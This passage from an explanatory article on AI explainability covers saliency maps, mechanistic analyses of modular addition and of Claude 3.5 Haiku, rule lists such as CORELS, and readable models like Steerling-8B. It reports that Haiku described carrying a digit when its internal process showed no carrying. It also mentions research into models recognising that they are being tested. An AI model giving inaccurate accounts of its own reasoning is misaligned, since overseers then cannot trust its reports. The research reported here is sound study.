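| Dogs, model relies on tag | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, normal model | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

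The maps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but often highlighted it almost as much when the model didn't. For plain gradients on dog photographs, the normal model's maps were closer to the ideal than those of the model that relied on the tag. So a bright tag on a heat map is weak evidence that the model uses the tag. When the cue was a blurred background, no method reliably revealed it, even to researchers who knew to look for it.

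A user who doesn't suspect a tag may also look only at images without one, where no map can highlight it. The researchers compared the two models' maps on such images and concluded that the maps would not alert a user to the problem. Their results are less clear-cut than this conclusion. For plain gradients on hand X-rays, the maps' similarity was 0.37, which the researchers class as weak, so the maps did differ. But a user with only the faulty model would have no normal model to compare it with.

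They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use. Some saw maps from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of an image. Among people who hadn't been warned about false cues, the median rating for a model that relied on one was 3 with SmoothGrad maps and 4 with no explanation. The maps seem to have made people slightly more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. A warning didn't lower the SmoothGrad rating. The only group to reject the model gave it a median rating of 2. That group had received a warning and used TCAV, a method that measures how much an output depends on a concept the user chooses in advance.

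*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some explanations may be able to detect unknown cues. Once someone suspects a particular cue, though, a better check than a heat map is to add the cue to other images and count how many outputs change, as Adebayo and colleagues did to find out which models relied on it.

### Heat maps in medicine

Medical researchers often use heat maps to show where an abnormality is. Arun and colleagues tested eight heat map methods on two sets of chest X-rays, 10,675 for collapsed lungs and 14,863 for pneumonia. They trained networks to detect each condition, then compared the heat maps with outlines or boxes marked around the abnormality. The table shows the best method, XRAI, which scores whole regions of an image, alongside two comparisons. A score of 1 would mean the map ranked every pixel inside the marked area above every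 pixel outside it.

| | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Best heat map method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average location in other patients | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the abnormality | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The map in the second row marks where the condition usually appears, without using the patient's X-ray. Only XRAI did significantly better than this on either dataset. XRAI also gave the most similar maps when the researchers retrained the network, but it failed their randomisation test on both datasets. Its maps may have been consistent partly because they didn't depend much on what the network had learned. Each of the eight methods failed at least one of the study's four criteria, which covered location, randomisation, retraining and a change of network design.

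A poor match with the marked area doesn't by itself show that a map is unfaithful. A network might recognise a collapsed lung from something else in the X-ray, such as a tube that doctors inserted to treat it, and a faithful map would then highlight the tube.

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists at locating ten findings in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. Grad-CAM was generally the best, but its overlap with the correct areas was on average 26.6% lower than the radiologists'. The networks were very good at detecting support devices, scoring 0.969 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Yet the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the device in only about 36% of cases. Either the networks detected devices from something else or the maps were wrong, and Saporta and colleagues say it is hard to know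 which.

Results from 2025 and 2026 vary widely. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability*, a radiologist examined 150 Grad-CAM maps from a network that reads three-dimensional scans. Only 37 highlighted the correct slice, and none accurately marked the core of the abnormality. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports much better results on 912 lung scans, with an average overlap with radiologists' outlines of 0.72 out of 1 and a pointing accuracy of 91%.

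Some evaluations still rely on whether heat maps look plausible to doctors. For *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray model from 2026, clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps of correctly classified images and rated their clinical plausibility 4.39 out of 5 on average. In 9% of the maps, they also saw signs that an artefact had influenced the model. The researchers could test this by removing the artefact from those X-rays and running the model again.

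## What does an analysis of a model's actual process look like?

In a process analysis, researchers propose what a network's parts compute, then test this by changing those parts. Heat maps also use the network's internal calculations, but they only give a score for each part of the picture.

The engineer of the invented loan network suspects that it calculates the ratio of debt to income. To look for this, the engineer could use a probe, a simple classifier trained to recover the ratio from the network's internal values. A successful probe would show that the information is there, but as Sawant and Krejčí point out, it wouldn't show whether or how the network uses it.

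The engineer can test this by ablation, which means switching off a component or replacing its output. The simplest ablation sets the output to zero. But if the component never outputs zero in normal use, that alone may make the rest of the network behave oddly, as a black box may when SHAP gives it an impossible applicant. A less disruptive ablation substitutes the component's average output.

Patching is a more precise method, which replaces the component's value with the one it had on a different input. The bank refused the applicant with an income of £30,000 and debts of £12,000, but would approve someone with the same debts and an income of £36,000. If the component carries the ratio, copying its value from the second application into the first should turn the refusal into an approval. Copying it from another refused application should leave the refusal unchanged. The engineer needs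 both tests, because damage to almost any part of a network can change its output.

### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) published one of the most complete process analyses in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They studied a very small transformer that they had trained to add numbers modulo 113, where totals wrap around to 0 after 112. A transformer is the type of network behind most language models. It keeps a list of numbers for each word or symbol in its input. Attention heads copy information between positions, and layers of units called neurons process the information at each position. The value a neuron passes on is its activation. This transformer had four attention heads and 512 neurons.

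The network had learned to represent numbers as angles, much as a clock face does. Each hour on a clock is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. These angles add up to 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, so 10 + 3 is 1 modulo 12.

The network works with the cosine and sine of each angle, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry. For x = 300° and y = 90°:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

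sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y = −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

These are the cosine and sine of 30°. The network then gives every possible answer a score, cos(x + y − z), where z is the angle of that answer. The correct answer gets the highest score.

On a single clock face, the numbers next to the right answer score almost as high as the right answer itself. The network gets around this by using several circles, each with a different step between consecutive numbers. The table adds a second circle to the example, with each number 150° further round than the one before.

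| Possible answer to 10 + 3 | Score with 30° steps | Score with 150° steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With the first circle alone, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answers score 0.87. Adding the second circle brings every wrong answer down to at most half the right answer's score. Extra circles matter more with 113 numbers, because on a single circle the best wrong answer would score 0.998. The trained network relied on five circles.

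Nanda and colleagues found evidence of this algorithm throughout the network. A sum of the five cosine scores accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's raw output scores. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula using only one circle accounted for more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activation.

A good fit could still be a coincidence, so the researchers also altered the network. The table gives its loss after each change. Loss is low when the network gives a high probability to the right answer, and giving all 113 answers equal probability would produce a loss of 4.73.

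| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activations with the fitted formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the parts of the activations that match the cosine or sine of the sum | 0.00000006 |
| Keep only the five circles in the output scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten combinations of neurons that carry the five cosines and sines | 0.00000012 |
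| Remove only those ten combinations | 5.27 |

The network's loss improved slightly when the researchers deleted everything the algorithm didn't need, and became worse than guessing when they deleted what it did need. The improvement means that the stripped-down network isn't an exact copy of the original, but the original's errors were so small that the deleted parts were probably leftovers from training.

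The network did leave such leftovers. It trained on 30% of the possible sums and at first memorised them. Nanda and colleagues tracked the circles during training and found that the network built most of the algorithm between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, while it was still bad at sums it hadn't seen. Its performance on those sums improved suddenly only afterwards, as it shed the memorised answers. Someone who tested only its answers to new sums would have missed most of this change.

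We would learn very little about this network from SHAP. In the clock example, suppose the output is 1 if the network's answer is "1" and 0 otherwise. The chance of that answer is 1/12 when we know neither number, and still 1/12 when we know only one. The two numbers therefore split the remaining 11/12 equally and score 11/24 each. These scores are correct, but they would be the same for any device that adds correctly modulo 12.

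### The Clock and the Pizza

The trigonometric identities require the network to multiply a value from one number by a value from the other. Attention heads can do this because they calculate how much to copy from each position and then multiply the copied values by that amount. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one network with normal attention and another in which every head always copied the same amount. Both learned to add modulo 59. They concluded that the first network used the algorithm above, which they called the Clock, and that the second used a different one, the Pizza.

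The Pizza algorithm also puts the numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. On a 12-hour clock, the halfway points for all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre. The table shows this for three sums whose answer is 1, one whose answer is 8, and one whose answer is 10.

| Sum | Answer | Direction of halfway point | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
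| 0 + 1 | 1 | 15° | 0.97 |
| 6 + 7 | 1 | 195° | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 15° | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 | 8 | none | 0 |
| 2 + 8 | 10 | none | 0 |

Doubling 15° gives 30°, the position of 1 on the clock. Doubling 195° gives 390°, which is the same position. The network can do this doubling without multiplying one input by the other, because |cos t| − |sin t| roughly equals cos 2t, and ordinary neurons can easily compute absolute values.

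The last two rows show the algorithm's weakness. When two numbers are opposite each other, the halfway point is the centre of the circle, whatever the answer is. No two of the 59 numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. Using several circles helps, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one may be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues cut the Pizza network down to one circle, it got only 32.8% of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4%. The Clock network needed only three circles to get every sum right.

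The raw output scores were the main evidence for the Pizza algorithm. Its formula multiplies the Clock's score by the halfway point's distance from the centre, so the network should give the correct answer a lower score for 10 + 3 than for 0 + 1. For a single circle in the second network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%.

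Zhong and colleagues also trained networks between these two extremes. As they let attention vary more, the networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and some seemed to combine the two. Many used neither algorithm. Of the one-layer networks that got every test sum right, only about a third arranged the numbers in circles at all.

Since the two networks agree on all 3,481 possible sums, no method that sees only their answers can tell them apart. Their raw scores provide more information. In the idealised formulas for one circle, the two numbers in 10 + 3 have SHAP scores of 0.5 each for the Clock and 0.13 each for the Pizza. But smaller, equal scores don't suggest that the Pizza uses a halfway point. Zhong and colleagues could use the raw scores to tell the networks apart because they already had two algorithms to compare.

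### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of a more general algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem, rather than separate algorithms. The theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be one of 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists.

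Each circle in the networks works roughly like one of these lists. It gives high scores to a group of possible answers, and the right answer is the one that gets a high score from every circle. In the earlier table, the first circle gave high scores to 0, 1 and 2, and the second eliminated 0 and 2.

McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in networks with one to four layers, with and without attention. The number of circles grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as their theory predicted. They compare the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that search a network of links in the same order but store their lists differently, so the algorithm is the same although the code may look different.

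In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, looking at all the neurons for one circle together instead of one at a time. In both networks, the inputs to these neurons formed the flat disc of halfway points that the Pizza algorithm predicts. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice.

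If they are right, the 2023 account of the modular addition network was partly wrong, despite its unusually strong evidence. The ablations still show that the network depends on a few circles and on the cosine and sine of the sum, a finding all these accounts share. The accounts differ on how the network gets from the two separate numbers to the sum, a step those ablations did not isolate. Zhong and colleagues also measured real differences between the two networks' scores, so part of the disagreement is about how different two procedures must be to count as different algorithms.

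A process analysis can also go wrong because researchers look for the wrong kind of pattern. Networks can learn to multiply modulo a prime number. In earlier studies, these networks seemed to use every possible circle at once, which suggested a very messy algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the apparent mess came from researchers' arranging the numbers in the order that suits addition.

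If we instead write each number as a power of the same base, multiplying numbers becomes adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, the network uses only a few circles and the algorithm is readable again.

### Splitting a language model into internal features

Most neurons in the addition network dealt with a single circle. In a large language model, however, a neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so knowing that it is active doesn't tell us much. This is apparently because the model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons.

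Researchers try to separate these concepts with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites a list of activations x as a sum of patterns,

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ.

Each pattern dᵢ is an internal feature, and aᵢ is how strongly that feature is active. Training reduces both the error in this sum and a penalty that keeps most of the aᵢ at zero.

Suppose two neurons represent three concepts with the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). If both activations are 1.4, the autoencoder could use the first two patterns at strength 1.4 each, or the third alone at strength 2. The penalty is lower for the third, so the autoencoder identifies one concept instead of two. Anthropic used the method on a one-layer transformer in 2023 and on a full-size model, Claude 3 Sonnet, in 2024.

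A list of active internal features doesn't show how one leads to another. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing these connections in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate what the model's neurons do in each layer. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024, had 30 million internal features. Replacing the neurons with the transcoder produces a "replacement model" whose parts people can try to interpret.

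The replacement model is a surrogate, and not a very accurate one by itself. The best replacement for a smaller test model predicted the same next word or word fragment as that model for only 50% of a set of prompts. The researchers had left out the prompts on which the original model was most confident.

To study a prompt, researchers therefore add an error term wherever the replacement model differs from the original, and they copy the original's attention patterns. The two models then give identical outputs for that prompt. These changes guarantee the match, so it isn't evidence that the models work in the same way.

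The tracing produces an attribution graph, a diagram whose arrows show how strongly each internal feature contributes to later ones and to the output. The researchers remove the weaker parts, which typically cuts the number of items to a tenth and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. The reduced graph can still have hundreds of items and tens of thousands of arrows, so they group similar internal features by hand and label the groups.

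Researchers treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it on the original model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph has one path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" and a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas group and activated a California group taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

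A feature attribution for this prompt might correctly give high scores to "Dallas" and "capital", but it couldn't score "Texas", because that word isn't in the input.

In another example, Haiku received a pregnant patient's symptoms and, when asked what other symptom to check for, suggested visual disturbances. The graph showed internal features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never named. When those features were suppressed, Haiku instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a different diagnosis that also appeared in the graph.

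### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Haiku adds 36 and 59 by a different method from the Clock or the one children learn at school. The attribution graph has two main paths. One estimates the size of the answer, with internal features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit, with a feature for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 leading to a feature for sums ending in 5. Haiku answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

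To work out what these internal features respond to, the researchers gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded when each feature was active. Some worked like entries in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the model needs this intermediate step because a feature switches on when a weighted sum of its inputs is high enough. A feature that responded directly to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it couldn't detect a total of 5 in a single step.

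They tested the graph by reversing the activation of one group at a time. When they reversed the group for "ends in 6", Haiku answered 98, as we would expect if the last digit now came from 9 + 9. But when they reversed the group for "ends in 9", Haiku answered 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. The graph correctly predicted which part of the answer would change, but not always what it would change to.

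The researchers also asked Haiku how it had found the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The graph for its answer in that conversation showed the same two paths as before and no carrying.

The graph is incomplete, so a missing step is only weak evidence that the model doesn't carry. The answer of 98 doesn't rule out carrying either, because 9 + 9 also carries a 1. The internal features for size are better evidence. In the school method, the tens digit depends on the sum of the last digits. But when the researchers suppressed "ends in 6", the estimate of about 92 hardly changed, and suppressing the estimate didn't affect the last-digit path.

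Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. If so, its explanation is a plausible account of how people add, and could have been the same whatever method the model used.

SHAP doesn't help to decide between the school method and the two paths, because any model that always adds correctly would get the same scores, as would a pocket calculator. For such a model, if we compare 36 + 59 with all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, then 36 and 59 each score about 0.495 for the answer 95. Scoring the four digits separately would give each about a quarter of the credit.

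The last-digit feature also turned up in text that had nothing obvious to do with arithmetic. In one example, Haiku had to predict the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. This is strong evidence for their interpretation, because the same change had the expected effect in a different setting.

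Such clear results are not typical. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They chose the published examples from those successes.

Their tests also have a weakness, because the way the researchers make each change guarantees that its effects on some internal features will match the graph. The researchers therefore rely mainly on changes in the model's output, such as a change to 98 or "Sacramento".

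The original graphs also took attention as given, so they showed what information moved between words but not why. A follow-up from Anthropic (2025) added a way to break down attention.

### Process analyses in 2026

Anthropic now uses these methods to investigate worrying behaviour in its models. According to Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, researchers usually start with a transcript in which a model did something concerning and look for the internal features that were active. These features might represent distress, for example, or awareness of being tested. Researchers can then look for the same features in other transcripts, or build an attribution graph to see what led to the behaviour.

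The main difficulty is that even a short transcript can produce thousands or millions of feature activations, many of which concern grammar or particular words. For the safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, researchers narrowed them down by comparing the model's activations on contrasting prompts.

Der and colleagues averaged the activations over a whole message before applying a sparse autoencoder, and tested this on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. One message wrongly stated that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. For that message, an ordinary autoencoder mostly picked out features for digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature in the averaged version represented wrong answers to number puzzles.

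They then had another language model judge the two methods on a set of messages. It preferred the averaged features as a complete description 77% of the time. But when it used them to pick the right message out of ten, it succeeded only 74% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary features. So the averaged features make it easier to find a broad problem, but they are worse at recording exactly what the message contained.

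Labels can also mislead, because researchers usually name an internal feature after the text that activates it, and that text may not show how the feature affects the output. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in another edition of *Circuits Updates*, report that a feature's connections to later parts of the model help predict whether changing the feature will change the model's behaviour.

*Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) trains Claude to translate its internal state into ordinary sentences, which are much easier to read than a graph. But a sentence about an activation can be plausible and wrong, like Haiku's account of carrying the 1, so it needs the same kind of test.

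Some researchers have become less interested in complete accounts of how a network works. Neel Nanda, who led the modular addition study, writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team now judges its work by measurable progress on tasks related to the safety of current models. An early influence on this approach was Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested. A partial analysis may be enough for such tasks if it identifies something researchers can change and then check.

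## Can a model be built so that its explanation is its process?

A model that consists of a short list of written rules is its own explanation, because it reaches its output by following those rules. Nobody has yet built a large language model that people can read in full like this, but some researchers now train language models with readable parts.

### A rule list as accurate as COMPAS

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, proposes using transparent models for such decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. One of her examples predicts whether a defendant will reoffend within two years:

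1. If the defendant is male and aged 18–20, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21–23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

A program called CORELS produced this list from ProPublica's Broward County records. In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) divided 6,907 of these records into ten parts and used each part in turn to test a list that CORELS had learned from the other nine. If a medium or high COMPAS score counts as a "yes", COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time, and the lists, all similar to this one, averaged 66.5%. The results varied by about two percentage points from one part to the next, so the lists and COMPAS were equally accurate for practical purposes.

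Anyone who reads the list can find faults in it. It predicts that a 19-year-old man with no record will reoffend and that a 19-year-old woman with three prior offences won't. It also leaves out how serious the current charge is. According to Rudin, COMPAS leaves this out too, and many judges may not know it. Angelino and colleagues don't recommend using these particular lists. Like COMPAS, the lists had higher false positive rates for black defendants than for white ones.

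CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

(share of training records it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules).

In this test λ was 0.005, so an extra rule had to correct at least 0.5% of the records to be worth adding. There are too many possible lists to try them all, but CORELS can rule out many at once. Suppose the best list so far has a total of 0.35, and a partial list of five rules already gets 33% of the records wrong. Every list that starts with those five rules has a total of at least 0.33 + 5 × 0.005 = 0.355, because the first rule that fits a defendant decides the case and later rules can't reverse those mistakes. CORELS therefore discards all of these lists. When it has nothing left to check, it has proved that no list made from its candidate rules has a lower total on the training records than the best one it found, though another kind of model might still do better.

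Models with fewer inputs also leave less room for clerical errors. Rudin imagines a 1% chance of a mistake in each entry on a form. At that rate, 73% of forms with 130 entries would contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% for a list that needs only age, sex and prior offences. The 73% figure overstates the problem for COMPAS if its violence score uses at most 26 inputs, as Rudin later accepted, but 23% of forms with 26 entries would still contain a mistake.

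### Why a simple model may exist

Rudin argues that a readable model need not be less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful features such as age or income, though many people assume it must be. Her argument starts from the Rashomon effect, in which many models fit the same dataset equally well. The more such models there are, the more likely it is that one of them is simple.

This is plausible for reoffending, which depends on many things that court files don't record, so a complex model may have little extra to learn from them. Rudin also cites a 2018 competition on credit data, in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. Transparent models did just as well, and one won a prize. In her own work on New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. The researchers gained more by reading their models, which exposed errors in the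 data that they could then correct.

But the argument doesn't guarantee a simple model for any particular problem, and Rudin presents it as a theory. It also allows for simple models that disagree. In three of the ten runs, CORELS added a rule that predicts reoffending for people aged 23–25 with two or three prior offences. A 24-year-old with two prior offences would therefore get a different prediction depending on which records CORELS had learned from. Each list fully explains its own prediction, but neither establishes what causes people to reoffend.

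### Objections to transparent models

Companies have little reason to sell a model that customers can copy onto a sheet of paper. Rudin sees policy as the only way around this. She suggests paying developers a lump sum for transparent models, or banning black boxes from some high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate transparent model exists. A weaker rule than the ban would require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate transparent alternatives are.

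Transparent models can also be hard to follow. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, argue that transparency is necessary for understanding but not enough. They cite a study in which people shown a decision tree tended to pick the top feature as the most important, which isn't always correct. When a tree is too large to read in full, a program can compare neighbouring branches to find what would have changed the result. This explanation is produced after the decision, but it is true of the model because it comes directly from the tree.

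Images and language are harder, because a rule about one pixel or one word means very little. Rudin describes a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training pictures. It might match a bird's head and throat to those of a clay-coloured sparrow, then add up the similarities to choose a species. These comparisons determine the output, and Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they were adapted from. But an ordinary deep network still calculates the similarities, so a user can see that two heads matched but not why.

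### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck is a similar compromise. The first part of the network turns the input into values for named concepts, and the second part calculates the output from those values alone. A network that identifies birds might use "red throat" and "curved beak" as concepts. If the second part is a weighted sum, anyone can check how much each concept contributed to the output.

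A concept's value may carry information that its name doesn't cover, a problem called concept leakage. Suppose a model that screens job applications has a concept called "sports", and each unit of it adds ten points to an applicant's score. The network gives men who mention football a value of 0.8 and women who mention it 0.6, so "sports" adds eight points for men and six for women. The explanation reports both contributions correctly, but the name "sports" doesn't show that two of the points depend on gender.

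A bottleneck can also lose accuracy when its list of concepts leaves out something useful. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes hybrid designs that add a side channel for the missing information. This recovers accuracy, but the output then depends partly on unnamed values.

### Steerling-8B

In August 2026, Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs published a hybrid of this kind, Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters. Guide Labs has a commercial interest in the results because it builds such models and offers this one through a product called Clarity.

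They set five conditions for a valid explanation:

- The parts it refers to must take part in computing the output.
- It must predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output changes when someone edits those parts.
- The edits must put the model in states that its training covered.
- The name of each part must accurately describe what the part carries.
- The parts must account for at least a stated share of the output, and the explanation must report the rest.

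A probe can fail the first condition by finding information that the model never uses. SHAP can fail the third by testing the model on applicants who could not exist, and a leaking concept fails the fourth.

Like other transformers, Steerling ends its main computation with a list of numbers, h, from which a final step scores every possible word. Guide Labs inserted a layer that splits this list into three parts:

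h = k + u + ε.

Here k is a weighted sum of patterns for 33,732 named concepts, u is a similar sum for 101,196 concepts without preset names, and ε is the remainder. Because the final step is linear, the score for a word is exactly the sum of the contributions from k, u and ε. After later training, the model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts at a time.

The sum is exact even if the concepts are useless, because ε is defined as whatever they miss. The concepts' contribution therefore matters more than the sum's exactness. Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions. This figure combines named and unnamed concepts, so people can read less of the output than it suggests. It also ignores whether each contribution is positive or negative. If named concepts add 6 to a word's score, unnamed ones subtract 5 and the remainder ε adds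 1, the concepts account for 11/12 of the total size, although the remainder equals half of the final score of 2.

The researchers tried removing ε from a smaller model, but its performance dropped sharply. Instead, they switch ε off at random during training, which encourages the model to rely on the concepts.

Language models produced the concept names by labelling text from 6.6 million documents. In a blind test, people rated how well names fitted the words typical of a concept. The automatic names scored 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people scored 3.50, and deliberately chosen near misses scored 2.72. So the names make sense to people, but the test can't show whether a concept in the trained model also carries other information.

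To limit leakage, the researchers often replaced the model's concept values with the correct labels early in training and penalised overlap between the named and unnamed parts. But their measure of overlap rose from 1.5 to 2.9 when they trained the model to follow instructions.

### Making a missing word familiar

Steerling also scores how much each word in its input matters. Such a score should reflect what the model would do without the word, but most language models were not trained on sentences with gaps. Steerling learned by filling in text in which a special marker had replaced some of the words. The marker can therefore represent a missing word, and replacing a word with it is a fair test of the word's effect.

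The published method is less direct. It uses integrated gradients, with the marker as the baseline. Madsen and colleagues' description of the whole path from the marker to the actual word as familiar to the model is strictly true only of the endpoints, because the model was trained on either a word or the marker, never a blend of the two.

### What the readable layer costs

Training took about 7.6 × 10²² arithmetic operations. The first stage, which covered nearly 90% of the training text, ran on 320 graphics processors for about 21 days. The concept layer makes up 4% of the model's parameters. In a version with only ten million parameters in its main network, the layer made up 89%, because the list of concepts stays the same length however small the model is.

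The researchers trained small models with and without the layer to measure its effect on performance. They found that the layer reduced performance by a small amount that stayed constant across scales. The largest of these runs used about 1/250 of the computing power that Steerling-8B needed, so applying this finding to large models is an extrapolation.

They also compared Steerling-8B with models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The table gives average percentage scores on seven tests for the base models and on six tests for the versions trained to follow instructions.

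| Model | Base version | Instruction version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not compared |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base version scored about 11% below the average of the other models, which is close to the "within 10%" that Madsen and colleagues report. The instruction version, which is closer to what people use, scored about 26% below. These models also differ in their training data, so we can't tell from the table how much of either gap comes from the concept layer.

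### What Steerling leaves opaque

Madsen and colleagues call their approach a "targeted guarantee" for particular questions and don't claim that people can understand the whole model. A user can see which concepts raised a word's score and can edit them, but the guarantee doesn't cover how the 32 ordinary transformer layers determine which concepts are active. If the modular addition network had a layer like this, it might show that "arithmetic" was active, which wouldn't help us tell whether the network was using the Clock or the Pizza algorithm.

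Steerling can also retrieve training texts that resemble its output. The researchers say this shows only similarity, so a retrieved text may not have influenced the answer.

### Transformers with few connections

OpenAI has tried to make the steps inside a transformer easier to follow. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained so that most of their weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection, are zero. Each neuron then has few connections for a researcher to trace.

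The researchers removed parts of these models until they had the smallest circuit that could still do a simple task. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. When the researchers disabled a circuit and left the rest of the network intact, performance on the task fell sharply, so the model depended on those parts.

Unlike Steerling, these models don't come with names for their parts, so people still have to work out what a circuit does, but they have much less to examine. The evidence comes from simple tasks. To connect this work with existing models, the researchers trained "bridges" that translate between the internal values of a sparse model and those of an ordinary one. People would still need to test an explanation of the sparse model on the ordinary one, because the two may compute the same thing differently.

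*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in such models can be explained individually, which was not true of the ordinary models it tested. But one weight can belong to several circuits and do something different in each, so an explanation that holds for one kind of text may not hold for another.

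## Do analyses of the internal process give one clear answer?

Analyses of the internal process usually don't give one clear answer. Researchers can often find several incompatible accounts of the same network that pass the same tests. Many of these analyses also describe an approximation of the network, so they are partly reconstructions themselves.

### Two readings of one network

XOR, short for "exclusive or", outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, a and b, is 1. Suppose a network computes it with two neurons, p = a + b and q = max(0, a + b − 0.5), and outputs 3p − 4q.

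| a | b | p | q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

To describe this as a series of logical steps, we have to decide how high each neuron's value must be for the neuron to count as "on".

- **Reading A:** p is on above 0.5 and q is on above 1. So p detects that at least one input is 1, q detects that both are, and the output is 1 when p is on and q is off.
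- **Reading B:** p is on above 1.5 and q is on above 0.25. So p detects that both inputs are 1, q detects that at least one is, and the output is 1 when q is on and p is off.

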